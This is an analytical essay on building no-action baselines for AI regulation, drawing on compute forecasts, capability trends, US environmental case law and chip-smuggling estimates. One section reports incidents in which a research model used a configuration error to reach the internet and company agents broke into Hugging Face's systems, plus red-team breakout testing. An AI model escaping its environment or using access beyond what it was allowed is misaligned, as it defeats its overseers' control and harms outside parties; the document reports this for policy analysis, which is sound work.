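Forecasts of the number of covered projects are more reliable, partly because compute is easier to measure than capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028.

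The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, which it projects to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. It assigns 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

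For models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, the median forecast is 24 models by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2028. The 90 percent range for 2028 is 45 to 148. Subtracting successive medians gives about 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. A static baseline of 17 new models a year would give 34 over 2027 and 2028 instead of 57.

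Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of 10 of the largest training run to date. Their median projection under that rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. A baseline that holds the annual count constant would then be nearly right, although each of those models would be far larger than its predecessors and possibly more dangerous.

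Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent range. This is limited evidence that the method works, because they had fitted it to data from the same years and some of the ranges are very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 operations in 2023. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024 is stronger evidence, because a separate count found 24 and they had not fitted the method to 2024 data. They did, however, use the recorded size of that year's largest model.

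Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 times a year is partly a judgment. They combined a rate of 6.3 from historical data with another analyst's forecast of 3.4, giving the forecast three times the weight. They also publish results for other weightings.

An assessor of a licence rule would still have to adapt the forecast. It covers the whole world, so for a national rule the assessor would use only the part to which the rule applies. The forecast also counts notable released models, while the licence applies to training runs, including those whose models stay inside the company. The two counts may differ greatly. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation described three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The assessor would need a separate estimate for runs that developers hide from everyone.

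Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast would be too high if regulation discourages developers from releasing models above a threshold. The baseline should exclude releases that an existing law such as the EU AI Act discourages, but include those that only the proposed licence rule would discourage.

### From capability to harm

Nothing in METR's data supports multiplying expected harm per run by the growth in time horizons, which on the 89-day trend would raise the harm from a typical run 17-fold in a year. One of the original paper's main authors warns in a January note for METR (2026) that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation.

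Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

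Capabilities also vary between kinds of work. The METR note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If those horizons also double every 131 days, they are roughly two years behind. Assessors should not use the software figure for harms that depend on such tasks.

The METR note calls speculation about tasks that last months "fraught". All the tasks in METR's suite at the time were self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work together. Extrapolating a horizon to several months of human work doesn't tell the assessor whether a model could, for example, run a long criminal operation.

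Evidence from real work points to slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 percent. The agents still failed more than half the time, on tasks far shorter than the 16 hours at which METR's old suite became unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that benchmark trends greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening.

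Naam's argument is strong for estimating how fast AI will speed up research. It's less clear for estimating harm, because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts, while a company needs an agent that works reliably. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance, would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. But real attempts are not independent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only with the tasks that had mixed results.

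The assessor therefore has to justify the assumed link between capability and harm in each case, and should show how much the estimate depends on it. The licence example holds harm at 1 unit a run to keep the arithmetic simple. If harm per run rose by 20 percent a year instead, the dynamic baseline would be 10 + (13 × 1.2) + (17 × 1.44), or about 50 units rather than 40. The total under the rule would also rise, because licensed models would become more capable too.

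### Safeguards and pauses that would happen anyway

Several AI companies paused some of their training in 2026 without a law requiring it. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It stopped training again for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found, then resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

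Suppose a licence rule had been in force in September and required an 11-day pause after any such escape. OpenAI would have complied, but if it would have paused for that long anyway, the rule should get no credit for the pause. An assessor who compared the rule with uninterrupted training would wrongly credit it with all 11 days. If the rule had required 30 days, the assessor could credit it with the other 19.

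What the developer does during a pause may matter more than the time lost. Even if all progress stopped for 11 days, the time horizon on the 89-day trend would be only about 8 percent lower than it would have been without the pause. The repairs could have a longer effect, but an assessor should be careful about how much harm they prevent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

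Some evidence suggests a broader shift. OpenAI says the work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent from January to September, and that growth picked up after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This growth belongs in the baseline for any rule proposed since then. However, the figure measures effort, and 77 percent more work could reduce harm by much more or much less than the 20 percent in the licence example.

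These responses also followed incidents. A no-action scenario in which AI causes more accidents should therefore assume that companies adopt more voluntary safeguards. A forecast in which harm rises but safeguards stay the same would exaggerate what a rule could achieve.

Developers might also have paused because they expected a rule, in which case evaluators can credit the rule with part of the pause even though it was not yet in force. If a developer had a 60 percent chance of pausing when nobody expected a rule, and a 90 percent chance when a rule seemed likely, then the expectation accounts for a third of the 90 percent, or about 3.7 days of an 11-day pause. This assumes that expecting a rule never makes a developer less likely to pause, which could be false if a company wants to finish its largest runs before the rule begins.

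Nobody outside the companies can observe these probabilities, so the assessor has to judge from circumstances. OpenAI gave security as its reason and paused directly after an escape, which suggests that it would have stopped in any case. The Indian Express reported that President Trump disagreed with the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. His opposition made a strict federal rule look less likely, which weakens the explanation that OpenAI paused because it expected one. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported the call, and companies that publicly favour slowing down could damage their reputations by not doing so.

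The no-action scenario has to start before developers began to expect the rule, so that changes they made in anticipation count as effects of the rule. If developers in the licence example made half of the 8-unit reduction only because they expected the rule, the no-action total is 36 units instead of 32, and the rule's effect is 16.8 instead of 12.8.

### Why a forecast conditional on a policy is not its effect

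An assessor without a good model may ask experts how much harm they expect if the government passes the licence rule, and how much if it doesn't. The difference between these conditional forecasts may not equal the rule's effect, because governments often pass laws after something has gone wrong. The worlds with the rule may therefore be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to it.

In another invented case, separate from the 40-unit example, there is a 50 percent chance of a serious AI incident before the government decides, and an incident is a sign of greater danger to come. The law reduces later harm by a third whether or not an incident occurs.

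| Before the decision | Chance | Chance that the law passes | Later harm without the law | Later harm with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 50% | 80% | 60 | 40 |
| No serious incident | 50% | 20% | 30 | 20 |

If the law passes, there is an 80 percent chance that an incident came before it, and expected harm is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36 units. If the law doesn't pass, there is an 80 percent chance that no incident occurred, and expected harm is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 units. Perfectly informed forecasters would give the same number for both questions, and a reader might conclude that the law does nothing. If the law reduced harm by a quarter instead of a third, the forecast with the law would be 40.5 units, and the law would look harmful.

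The effect comes from comparing the two outcomes within each situation and then averaging:

effect = 0.5 × (60 − 40) + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 15 units prevented

This works only if the assessor has identified everything that influences both the law and the harm. Incidents are a likely example, and so is fast progress in AI, which may both worry legislators and increase the danger. Overlooking either could make the law look less effective than it is. Overlooking the competence of regulators could have the opposite effect, since a country with competent regulators may be more likely to pass a licence rule and also safer without one.

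The assessor can describe the world on the morning of the vote, including any incidents so far, and ask what would happen if the bill passed or failed by a single vote because one legislator was ill. Forecasters then have little reason to infer anything about the world from the result. They may still disagree about what the law would do, which is the disagreement the assessor wants to hear about.

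Most published AI forecasts don't address a particular policy. Cotra forecast the time horizon at the end of 2026, and Kumar and Manning extrapolated from trends. Such a forecast isn't a safe substitute for a no-action scenario, because a forecaster who thinks a rule might pass has already allowed for some of its effect.

In the licence example, suppose an expert gives the rule a 25 percent chance of passing and accepts the example's figures of 40 units without it and 19.2 with it. If the chance of passing is unrelated to how dangerous the world is, the expert's overall forecast is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 19.2 = 34.8 units. An assessor who used 34.8 as the baseline would report an effect of 15.6 units instead of 20.8. The assessor has to ask for the expert's probability that the rule passes and work backwards to the right baseline: (34.8 − 0.25 × 19.2) ÷ 0.75 = 40.

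## Whether to count development that goes ahead without permits or funding

In the licence example, the 19.2 units of expected harm under the rule include harm from developers who train without a licence. Without the rule, developers would carry out 40 training runs over three years. The rule leads them to drop 4, get licences for 30 and carry out the other 6 illegally. A licensed run has 0.4 units of expected harm because the licence requires safeguards. An unlicensed run has 1.2 units, more than the 1 unit it would have had without the rule, because a developer who is hiding from the authority also avoids outside testers.

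harm with the rule = (30 × 0.4) + (6 × 1.2) = 12 + 7.2 = 19.2

The total should include the six illegal runs because the harm they cause is as real as any other. It is less clear how to treat runs that would have broken some other law even without the licence rule, or work that moves to a different funder or country.

### Four situations that people confuse

Sometimes a developer has no approval because nobody requires one. The licence rule doesn't exist in the no-action scenario, so the label "unlicensed" doesn't meaningfully apply to any of the 40 runs. The assessor counts them all as ordinary expected activity.

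In other cases a developer needs permission and goes ahead without it. Some developers evade the licence rule when it applies, and without it some may still break existing laws, for example by training on chips smuggled past export controls. The assessor counts these runs in both scenarios at the rate they are likely to happen, although estimating how many runs developers hide is a separate problem.

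A government may also refuse to fund a project that a private investor then pays for. This is legal, and the refusal may have changed only who paid and when the project started.

Finally, the work may move to a different developer, perhaps in a country where the rule doesn't apply. This is called displacement. If the work moves abroad, an assessor who counts only domestic runs will record a reduction even if the danger is unchanged. For harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, the assessor has to count the replacement run too.

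### The 1981 guidance on "no action"

US agencies have faced a similar question under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires them to study the environmental effects of their major decisions and of the alternatives. The best-known answer comes from the Council on Environmental Quality, the office under the president that oversaw how agencies applied the Act. Its *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gives "no action" two meanings.

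When an agency updates a plan for land it already manages, "no action" means continuing the present management. The Council thought that imagining no management at all would be a "useless academic exercise". When an agency decides whether to allow a specific project, "no action" means the project doesn't take place.

Both meanings of "no action" have equivalents in AI governance. If a country already licenses training runs and is considering stricter conditions, the no-action scenario keeps the current conditions. If the licensing authority is deciding on one license application, the no-action scenario is a refusal.

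Even when an agency refuses permission for a project, others may still act. The Council told agencies to include "predictable actions by others" in the analysis. In its example, an agency refuses permission for a railway to a facility, and someone builds a road instead, which brings more trucks. The agency should then compare the railway with the road and its trucks. Comparing the railway with an empty landscape would overstate what the refusal achieves. Ahmad likewise points out in *The Baseline Bar*, a 2017 law article, that "no action" does not mean that nothing happens.

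The road in this example is presumably legal, and the Council on Environmental Quality did not discuss what to do if it weren't. In a neighbouring answer, the Council said that a conflict with the law doesn't necessarily make an alternative unreasonable. But that answer is about options a government might choose, such as one that Congress would first have to authorise, so it is weak support for counting violations by private developers. The word "predictable" is a better basis for counting them. If an authority can predict that a developer will train without a licence, leaving out that training run makes the forecast less accurate.

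The official copy of the guidance carries a notice that the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn it and that readers should not treat it as the Council's current view. According to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026), President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council to issue government-wide regulations. The Council removed those regulations, which the guidance explained, through an interim rule in 2025 and made the removal final on 8 January 2026 in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

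The Act itself and each agency's own procedures now govern environmental reviews. Pillsbury's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a law-firm summary, reports that the Council concluded it had no authority to bind other agencies. The Council still advises them, and in September 2025 it issued non-binding guidance that agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. In the Council's view, agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or outside their regulatory authority. An agency might now argue that the replacement road is a separate project and leave it out.

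In February the Department of the Interior also cut back its rules, rescinding more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The department's policies are now in a handbook. Finding out how a US agency treats the actions of others therefore requires checking that agency's current procedures.

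None of this weakens the reasoning in the railway example, which an AI assessor would be using only by analogy. Ahmad quotes a federal appeals court that described a baseline as a practical requirement of environmental analysis and "not an independent legal requirement". To know what its refusal would change, an agency still needs to forecast what others would do, whether or not a regulation requires it.

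### How much proof assumed development needs

An agency may claim that other development will happen whatever it decides. US courts have considered how much evidence such a claim needs, mostly in disputes over roads. *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations*, an article by the law firm Nossaman, describes a split between two federal appeals courts, the Ninth and Fourth Circuits.

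The more permissive decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Laguna Greenbelt v. United States Department of Transportation* (1994). Community groups challenged a 17.5-mile toll road in Orange County, California. The traffic forecasts relied on population projections that assumed the road would open by 1995, so the groups argued that the agency had never described conditions without it. The court accepted the forecasts because existing or committed land uses that did not depend on the road already took up 98.5 percent of the land in the area it would serve. Traffic was also heavy enough to justify a new road even without further growth.

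In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), the Fourth Circuit ruled against agencies that wanted to build a 20-mile toll road near Charlotte. The agencies took their "no build" figures from a regional planning body, whose model divided the area into 571 zones and predicted growth in each, partly from how long residents would take to get to work. The model's road network included the proposed toll road, so the "no build" scenario already had the shorter journeys and the growth they would attract. As a result, the road appeared to cause very little development.

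The agencies' first forecast showed more traffic in 2035 without the road than with it, which was a visible warning sign. When conservation groups asked whether the "no build" figures included the road, the agencies lowered the figures and said they had overestimated them by mistake. They kept denying that the "no build" forecast included the road until the case reached court.

The split is narrower than Nossaman suggests. The Fourth Circuit ruled against the agencies because they had hidden the assumption and given the public false answers, and it did not decide whether they could use the planning data. It also distinguished *Laguna* because nothing in the North Carolina record showed that the area was nearly full.

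In 2023, the same court approved a baseline that started from similar plans. The case, *No Mid-Currituck Bridge-Concerned Citizens v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (FindLaw), concerned a toll bridge to North Carolina's Outer Banks. Local land-use plans assumed that the bridge would exist. The agencies worked backwards from those plans and published estimates of 13,200 homes and hotel rooms by 2035 with the bridge and 10,800 without it. The bridge's estimated effect on development was the difference, 2,400 units. Using the plans unchanged for both scenarios would have made that effect zero.

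The courts still differ somewhat. The Ninth Circuit tolerated traffic forecasts that assumed the project would be built, while the Fourth Circuit has said that courts find violations when a baseline makes that assumption. For an assessor, the method in the bridge case is better than either legal minimum because it separates growth that depends on the decision from growth that doesn't.

A government could easily make the same mistake with AI when deciding whether to permit a very large data centre. If its no-action scenario forecasts training runs from industry plans that already include the building, refusing the permit will seem to change nothing. The assessor has to identify the forecast runs that could not happen without the new data centre, remove them, and publish the figures before and after.

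### The coal leases and perfect substitution

A stronger claim is that refusing an activity changes nothing because someone else will do exactly the same amount of it. US agencies have made this argument, known as "perfect substitution", about coal, and E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes it as recurring.

The leading example is the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had approved four federal coal leases that would extend the life of two mines in Wyoming. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of US coal, and burning that much would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 6 percent of the country's emissions in 2008. The Bureau nevertheless concluded that the leases would not raise national emissions, because other mines would supply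 the same amount of coal if it refused them.

The court rejected this for two reasons. First, the Bureau lacked evidence, because it had not examined how much coal other producers had, how quickly they could extract it or how much more it would cost.

The court also found the assumption irrational. The Bureau expected replacement coal to be more expensive, and buyers normally use less of something when its price rises. A government forecast that the Bureau relied on included a case in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 than in the main projection, and the country used 16 percent less of it. The Bureau replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price. But total demand grows in both scenarios, so its growth doesn't show that the difference between them is zero.

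The decision doesn't rule out all claims of substitution, and a well-supported claim of high substitution might have survived. Wyoming argued that the replacement coal would come from the same low-cost region, in which case the price might hardly have changed, but the court answered that the Bureau had never said this in its analysis. The ruling's practical effect was also modest, since the court ordered a new analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

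An assessor who accepts that some substitution will happen still needs to estimate how much. The basic economics is simple. When one producer withdraws, the price rises until extra output from other producers and lower use by buyers together fill the gap. If each one-dollar rise makes other producers add s tons and makes buyers give up d tons, then:

share replaced = s ÷ (s + d)

Substitution is perfect only if buyers ignore the price completely (d = 0), or if other producers can expand without limit at the old price. If, for illustration, other producers added three tons for every ton that buyers gave up, they would replace 75 percent of the lost coal, and national coal use would fall by 57.5 million tons a year. Emissions would fall by about 96 million tons if clean energy filled the gap, and by less if power companies burned gas instead, so both the Bureau's figure of zero and the full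 382 million tons would be wrong.

Uncertainty about the share does not justify leaving the effect out. In *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003), a case the Tenth Circuit discusses, the Eighth Circuit rejected an agency's argument that it need not consider how a new coal railway would affect air quality because the exact impact was speculative. If the assessor can't defend a single figure for substitution, a range is much better than an unexplained 0 or 100 percent.

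### Whether rivals would build the model anyway

AI developers can make the same argument, that if they don't build a model, their rivals will. It can also appear in a company's own safety rules, as a clause about competitors' models. The coal case suggests asking which rival would build the model, whether that rival has enough chips and skilled staff, when the model would be ready, and what safeguards it would have.

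There are two reasons to expect more substitution in AI than in coal. Computing power that one developer doesn't use may be available to another. A rival that already has a similar model can also take over customers without training a new one, because one model can serve any number of customers if there is enough hardware to run it.

At the frontier, though, few companies can train a comparable model, so the replacement may come late or be less capable. A year's delay prevents a year of harm and gives people time to prepare. One developer's restraint may also reduce the pressure on its rivals to hurry. Some of Anthropic's rivals supported its chief executive's call for a slowdown, which suggests that the companies' plans depend partly on one another. This is weak evidence, because it is much easier to support a slowdown than to slow down.

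The replacement model may also be more dangerous or less dangerous than the original. The assessor therefore needs a second number, the relative harm, which is the expected harm of a replacement divided by the expected harm of the model it replaces. Restraint reduces total harm only if:

share replaced × relative harm < 1

If rivals replace 75 percent of the work and their models are 1.2 times as harmful as the developer's, restraint reduces harm by 10 percent (0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9). If their models are 1.5 times as harmful, restraint increases harm by 12.5 percent (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). A careful developer can therefore argue coherently that stopping would make the world more dangerous. But the argument depends on two numbers that nobody can observe directly, and the developer has a commercial interest in both. Without evidence for those numbers, an assessor should give the argument no more weight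 than the court gave the Bureau's.

The answer also depends on who is making the decision. Suppose five companies could train a certain model. If any one of them stopped, another would go ahead, but if a treaty bound all five, no one would be left to replace them. An assessor who applied a single company's replacement rate to the treaty would conclude that the treaty was useless, when it might prevent the model altogether. A national licence rule is in between, since it binds domestic developers but not foreign ones.

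In the licence example, the effect of 20.8 units assumes that nobody replaces the 4 dropped runs. The effect has three parts:

| Change under the rule | Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs become safer | 30 × (1 − 0.4) | 18 |
| 4 runs do not happen | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| 6 runs become more dangerous | 6 × (1 − 1.2) | −1.2 |
| Total | | 20.8 |

If foreign developers replaced all 4 dropped runs, at 1.2 units of expected harm each, they would add 4.8 units and reduce the rule's effect to 16. Each replacement would need to carry 5.2 units to cancel the effect entirely. The objection that someone else will do it anyway is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a rule that mainly makes the work safer. The objection gains strength if licensed developers also lose business to less careful rivals abroad, so the assessor should check for displacement among the 30 as well.

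### When a government refuses to pay

Public funding raises a milder form of the same question. If a government is considering whether to fund a project, the no-action scenario is that it doesn't, but the project might still go ahead without that funding.

The two toll-road disputes that the agencies won differed on this point. The builders of the Orange County road used no federal money and little state money, and the local agency responsible for it sold $1.2 billion in bonds. The federal government was involved only because the road connected with an interstate highway. Withholding a federal subsidy would therefore have changed nothing, but refusing to approve the connection might have changed a great deal.

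The bridge to the Outer Banks stalled when North Carolina withdrew its funding. By the time the state restored the money, more than three years had passed since the agencies issued their final environmental statement, so they had to re-examine it. Their forecast of average daily traffic on the bridge had fallen by 39 percent, from 12,600 vehicles for 2035 to 7,700 for 2040. Both projects could charge tolls, so an assessor could not tell from the prospect of revenue alone whether other funders would step in.

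For AI, the assessor can start with earlier applicants that narrowly missed public funding. They probably resemble those that narrowly succeeded, so the share that went ahead with private money is a reasonable first estimate of the share of funded projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The estimate may be poor for the largest projects, which few investors can afford.

The source of the money can also change how dangerous a project is. Suppose a government is considering grants for 10 AI projects, and 6 of them would find private investors if it refused. Each grant would require safety testing that lowers a project's expected harm from 1 unit to 0.8. Total expected harm would be 8 units with the grants and 6 without them. The grants would therefore add 2 units of harm, not 8, which the government can weigh against the benefits of the 4 extra projects. If 9 of the 10 would find private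 money, expected harm without the grants would be 9 units, and the grants would reduce it by 1.

If the measure is to end existing grants, the signs of these results are reversed, as with any repeal.

### Violations that already exist

Some developers may be breaking a law before the new measure takes effect. California courts have considered a related situation, in which pollution exceeded the level an existing regulation would have allowed if it had taken full effect on time.

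In *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil v. State Air Resources Board* (2018), which Nossaman describes, California's air regulator wanted to delay parts of a regulation that required cleaner trucks and buses. The regulator left required pollution cuts that had not yet happened out of its baseline, which made the delay look less harmful. The plaintiffs complained that it had measured the delay against a "fictional universe" in which those requirements did not exist. The court upheld the baseline because it described the environment as it actually was, including any effect the regulation had already had.

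The court relied on the California Supreme Court's refinery decision. In the refinery case, actual pollution was lower than the permits allowed, while in the truck case it was higher than the law would soon allow. Both courts let the evaluation use actual conditions as the baseline.

This follows from California's definition of a baseline as present conditions, and it shouldn't be applied to a no-action scenario. Suppose trucks emit 100 units of pollution today, the law requires 80 next year, and a delay would keep emissions at 100. If the regulator expects three-quarters of the required cut to happen on time, the no-action forecast is 85.

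| Compared with | Pollution there | Increase caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 100 | 0 |
| Expected conduct under the existing law | 85 | 15 |
| Full compliance with the existing law | 80 | 20 |

The delay causes 15 units of pollution. Comparing it with present conditions leaves out all 15, while comparing it with full compliance wrongly attributes another 5 units to the delay, which would have occurred anyway because some fleets would have missed the deadline.

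The case for using expected conduct is that the effect formula uses what would actually happen without the measure. If an assessor removes every violation from the forecast, the baseline becomes a scenario that nobody expects.

A serious objection to counting unpermitted development in the baseline is that it can reward violators. Suppose a developer illegally trains a model with 1.2 units of expected harm, then applies for permission to keep running it without new safeguards. Measured against expected conduct, approval adds no expected harm, because the model is already running. A developer that had waited for permission would have to justify the full 1.2 units. If authorities decided this way, developers would learn to train models first and apply for permission afterward.

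Much of this problem comes from treating the authority's own enforcement as fixed. If the authority can shut the model down, refusing the application and enforcing the refusal would remove the 1.2 units, so approval does add them. The violation belongs in the no-action scenario only to the extent that the authority could not stop it or realistically would not. An authority should not count its own unwillingness to enforce the law as a fact about the outside world, just as a legislature considering whether to repeal a statute should not treat that statute as beyond its control.

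Even so, some violations will continue whatever the authority does, and the forecast has to include them. The authority can still fine a developer that broke the law or refuse it a licence, but that is a question of penalties and fairness, and it doesn't require leaving the illegal run out of the baseline. Ahmad proposes building into the no-action alternative a "baseline bar" that would halt projects that fail set environmental, social or economic measures. A limit like that may be good policy, but it is a standard for how people should act, and merging it with a forecast would make it harder to see how far actual conduct is from the limit.

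### Two baselines for the licence example

The practical answer is to calculate the result twice, once with the conduct the assessor expects and once with everyone obeying the law. The assessor should state whether the second calculation assumes full compliance with the new rule, existing laws or both.

In the licence example, full compliance with the new rule would mean that developers still dropped 4 runs but obtained licences for all 36 that remained. Harm under the rule would be 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 units, and the effect would rise from 20.8 to 25.6. Every run that goes ahead without a licence reduces the effect by 0.8 units, the difference between 1.2 and 0.4:

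effect = 25.6 − (0.8 × number of unlicensed runs)

If there were 12 unlicensed runs instead of 6, the effect would be 16 units. It would fall to zero at 32 unlicensed runs, when nearly all the remaining developers would be ignoring the rule and operating more dangerously than before.

Suppose that 5 of the 6 unlicensed runs would have broken an existing law even without the licence rule. The assessor might want to remove them from the baseline, on the grounds that it should not include illegal activity. There are several ways to do this, and they give different results.

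| Treatment of the runs | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conduct in both scenarios | 40 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| Full compliance with the new rule only | 40 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Five illegal runs left out of the no-action scenario only | 35 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| Five illegal runs left out of both scenarios | 35 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| Full compliance with existing law and the new rule | 35 | 12.4 | 22.6 |

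The result of 15.8 is an error because it counts the 5 runs as effects of the licence rule, although they happen in both scenarios. An opponent of the rule could produce this result by insisting on a "lawful" baseline and then counting actual violations after the rule takes effect.

Leaving the 5 runs out of both scenarios is at least consistent, and the result, 21.8, is close to the correct 20.8. The 1-unit difference is the harm the rule adds by making each of those runs 0.2 units more dangerous. The larger problem is that residual risk appears to be 13.2 units instead of 19.2, because the 6 units of harm that the 5 runs still cause are left out. A government that saw only the lower number might decide that it needed no inspectors.

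The figure of 25.6 depends on the odd assumption that the developers behind the 5 runs would break existing law without the rule but would all obey the new one. This might be true if the licensing authority had much better inspectors than the existing regulator, but the assessor would have to show it.

In the last row, everyone obeys both laws. The 5 illegal runs don't happen in either scenario. Under the rule, developers drop 4 of the other 35 runs and get licences for the remaining 31. This assumes that obeying the existing law means cancelling the 5 runs. If their developers could comply by, for example, filing a missing form, the runs would go ahead legally in the no-action scenario and get licences under the rule, and the effect would be 25.6 again.

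The expected-conduct result should be the main estimate because it is the only one that forecasts what will happen. The full-compliance result is also useful for judging enforcement. Harm under the licence rule is 19.2 units with expected conduct and 14.4 if all 36 remaining runs have licences, so perfect enforcement could prevent up to 4.8 more units. The government can compare that reduction with the cost of inspectors. If it is assessing a new inspection programme, the no-action scenario for the programme is the licence rule with expected conduct, which results in 19.2 units of harm.

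An assessor may still want to assume full compliance for simplicity. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted a nuclear regulator's similar assumption that radioactive waste storage would never leak. As the Tenth Circuit explains, the regulator used that assumption for a limited purpose and not to choose between two options. The regulator had also overestimated the environmental effects overall, and the subject was at the frontiers of science, where courts defer more to experts.

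Those conditions are also a sensible test for the full-compliance assumption. If the licence rule's costs were equivalent to 10 units of harm, the rule would be worthwhile whether its benefit was 20.8 or 25.6 units, so the assumption would matter little. If the costs were equivalent to 23 units, the rule would pass with full compliance and fail with expected conduct, so the assumption would decide the result. An assessor would also have little claim to special deference. Frontier AI is new science, but whether companies obey a rule when inspectors rarely visit is an ordinary question about incentives, and regulators in other industries have evidence on it.

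## Estimating the amount of unreported development

The licence example includes 6 illegal training runs. A real assessor would have to estimate that number, because developers who break a rule seldom report doing so. Official records also omit smuggled chips, models that companies use only internally and projects that governments keep secret. Of these, smuggled chips have the best data, but estimates still span a very wide range.

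### Chips that reach China despite export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has the most detailed estimate. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

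Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, reduced the count because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (mostly between 204 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gave 700,000.

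It then averaged random draws from the two distributions, which, as it notes, narrows the range. That is hard to justify if one of the methods is wrong, because the truth could then be anywhere in the other method's range. Treating the two methods as equally likely alternatives would give a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which seems safer for a baseline.

The first method depends mostly on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, while a note to the same report gives 10 to 60 percent. The estimate draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The median total of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the median detection rate of 25 percent imply that the model counts roughly 130,000 from the known cases as having reached China. If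 that number is right, a detection rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1.3 million, and 80 percent implies about 160,000.

The known cases are also uncertain. The alleged total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of it. In one, a cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

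Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Washington think tank CNAS extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, those chips would account for about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. CNAS also argues that existing laws make detailed data difficult to collect. Epoch AI reports that ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

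The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's second method uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. If CNAS misjudged the market, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

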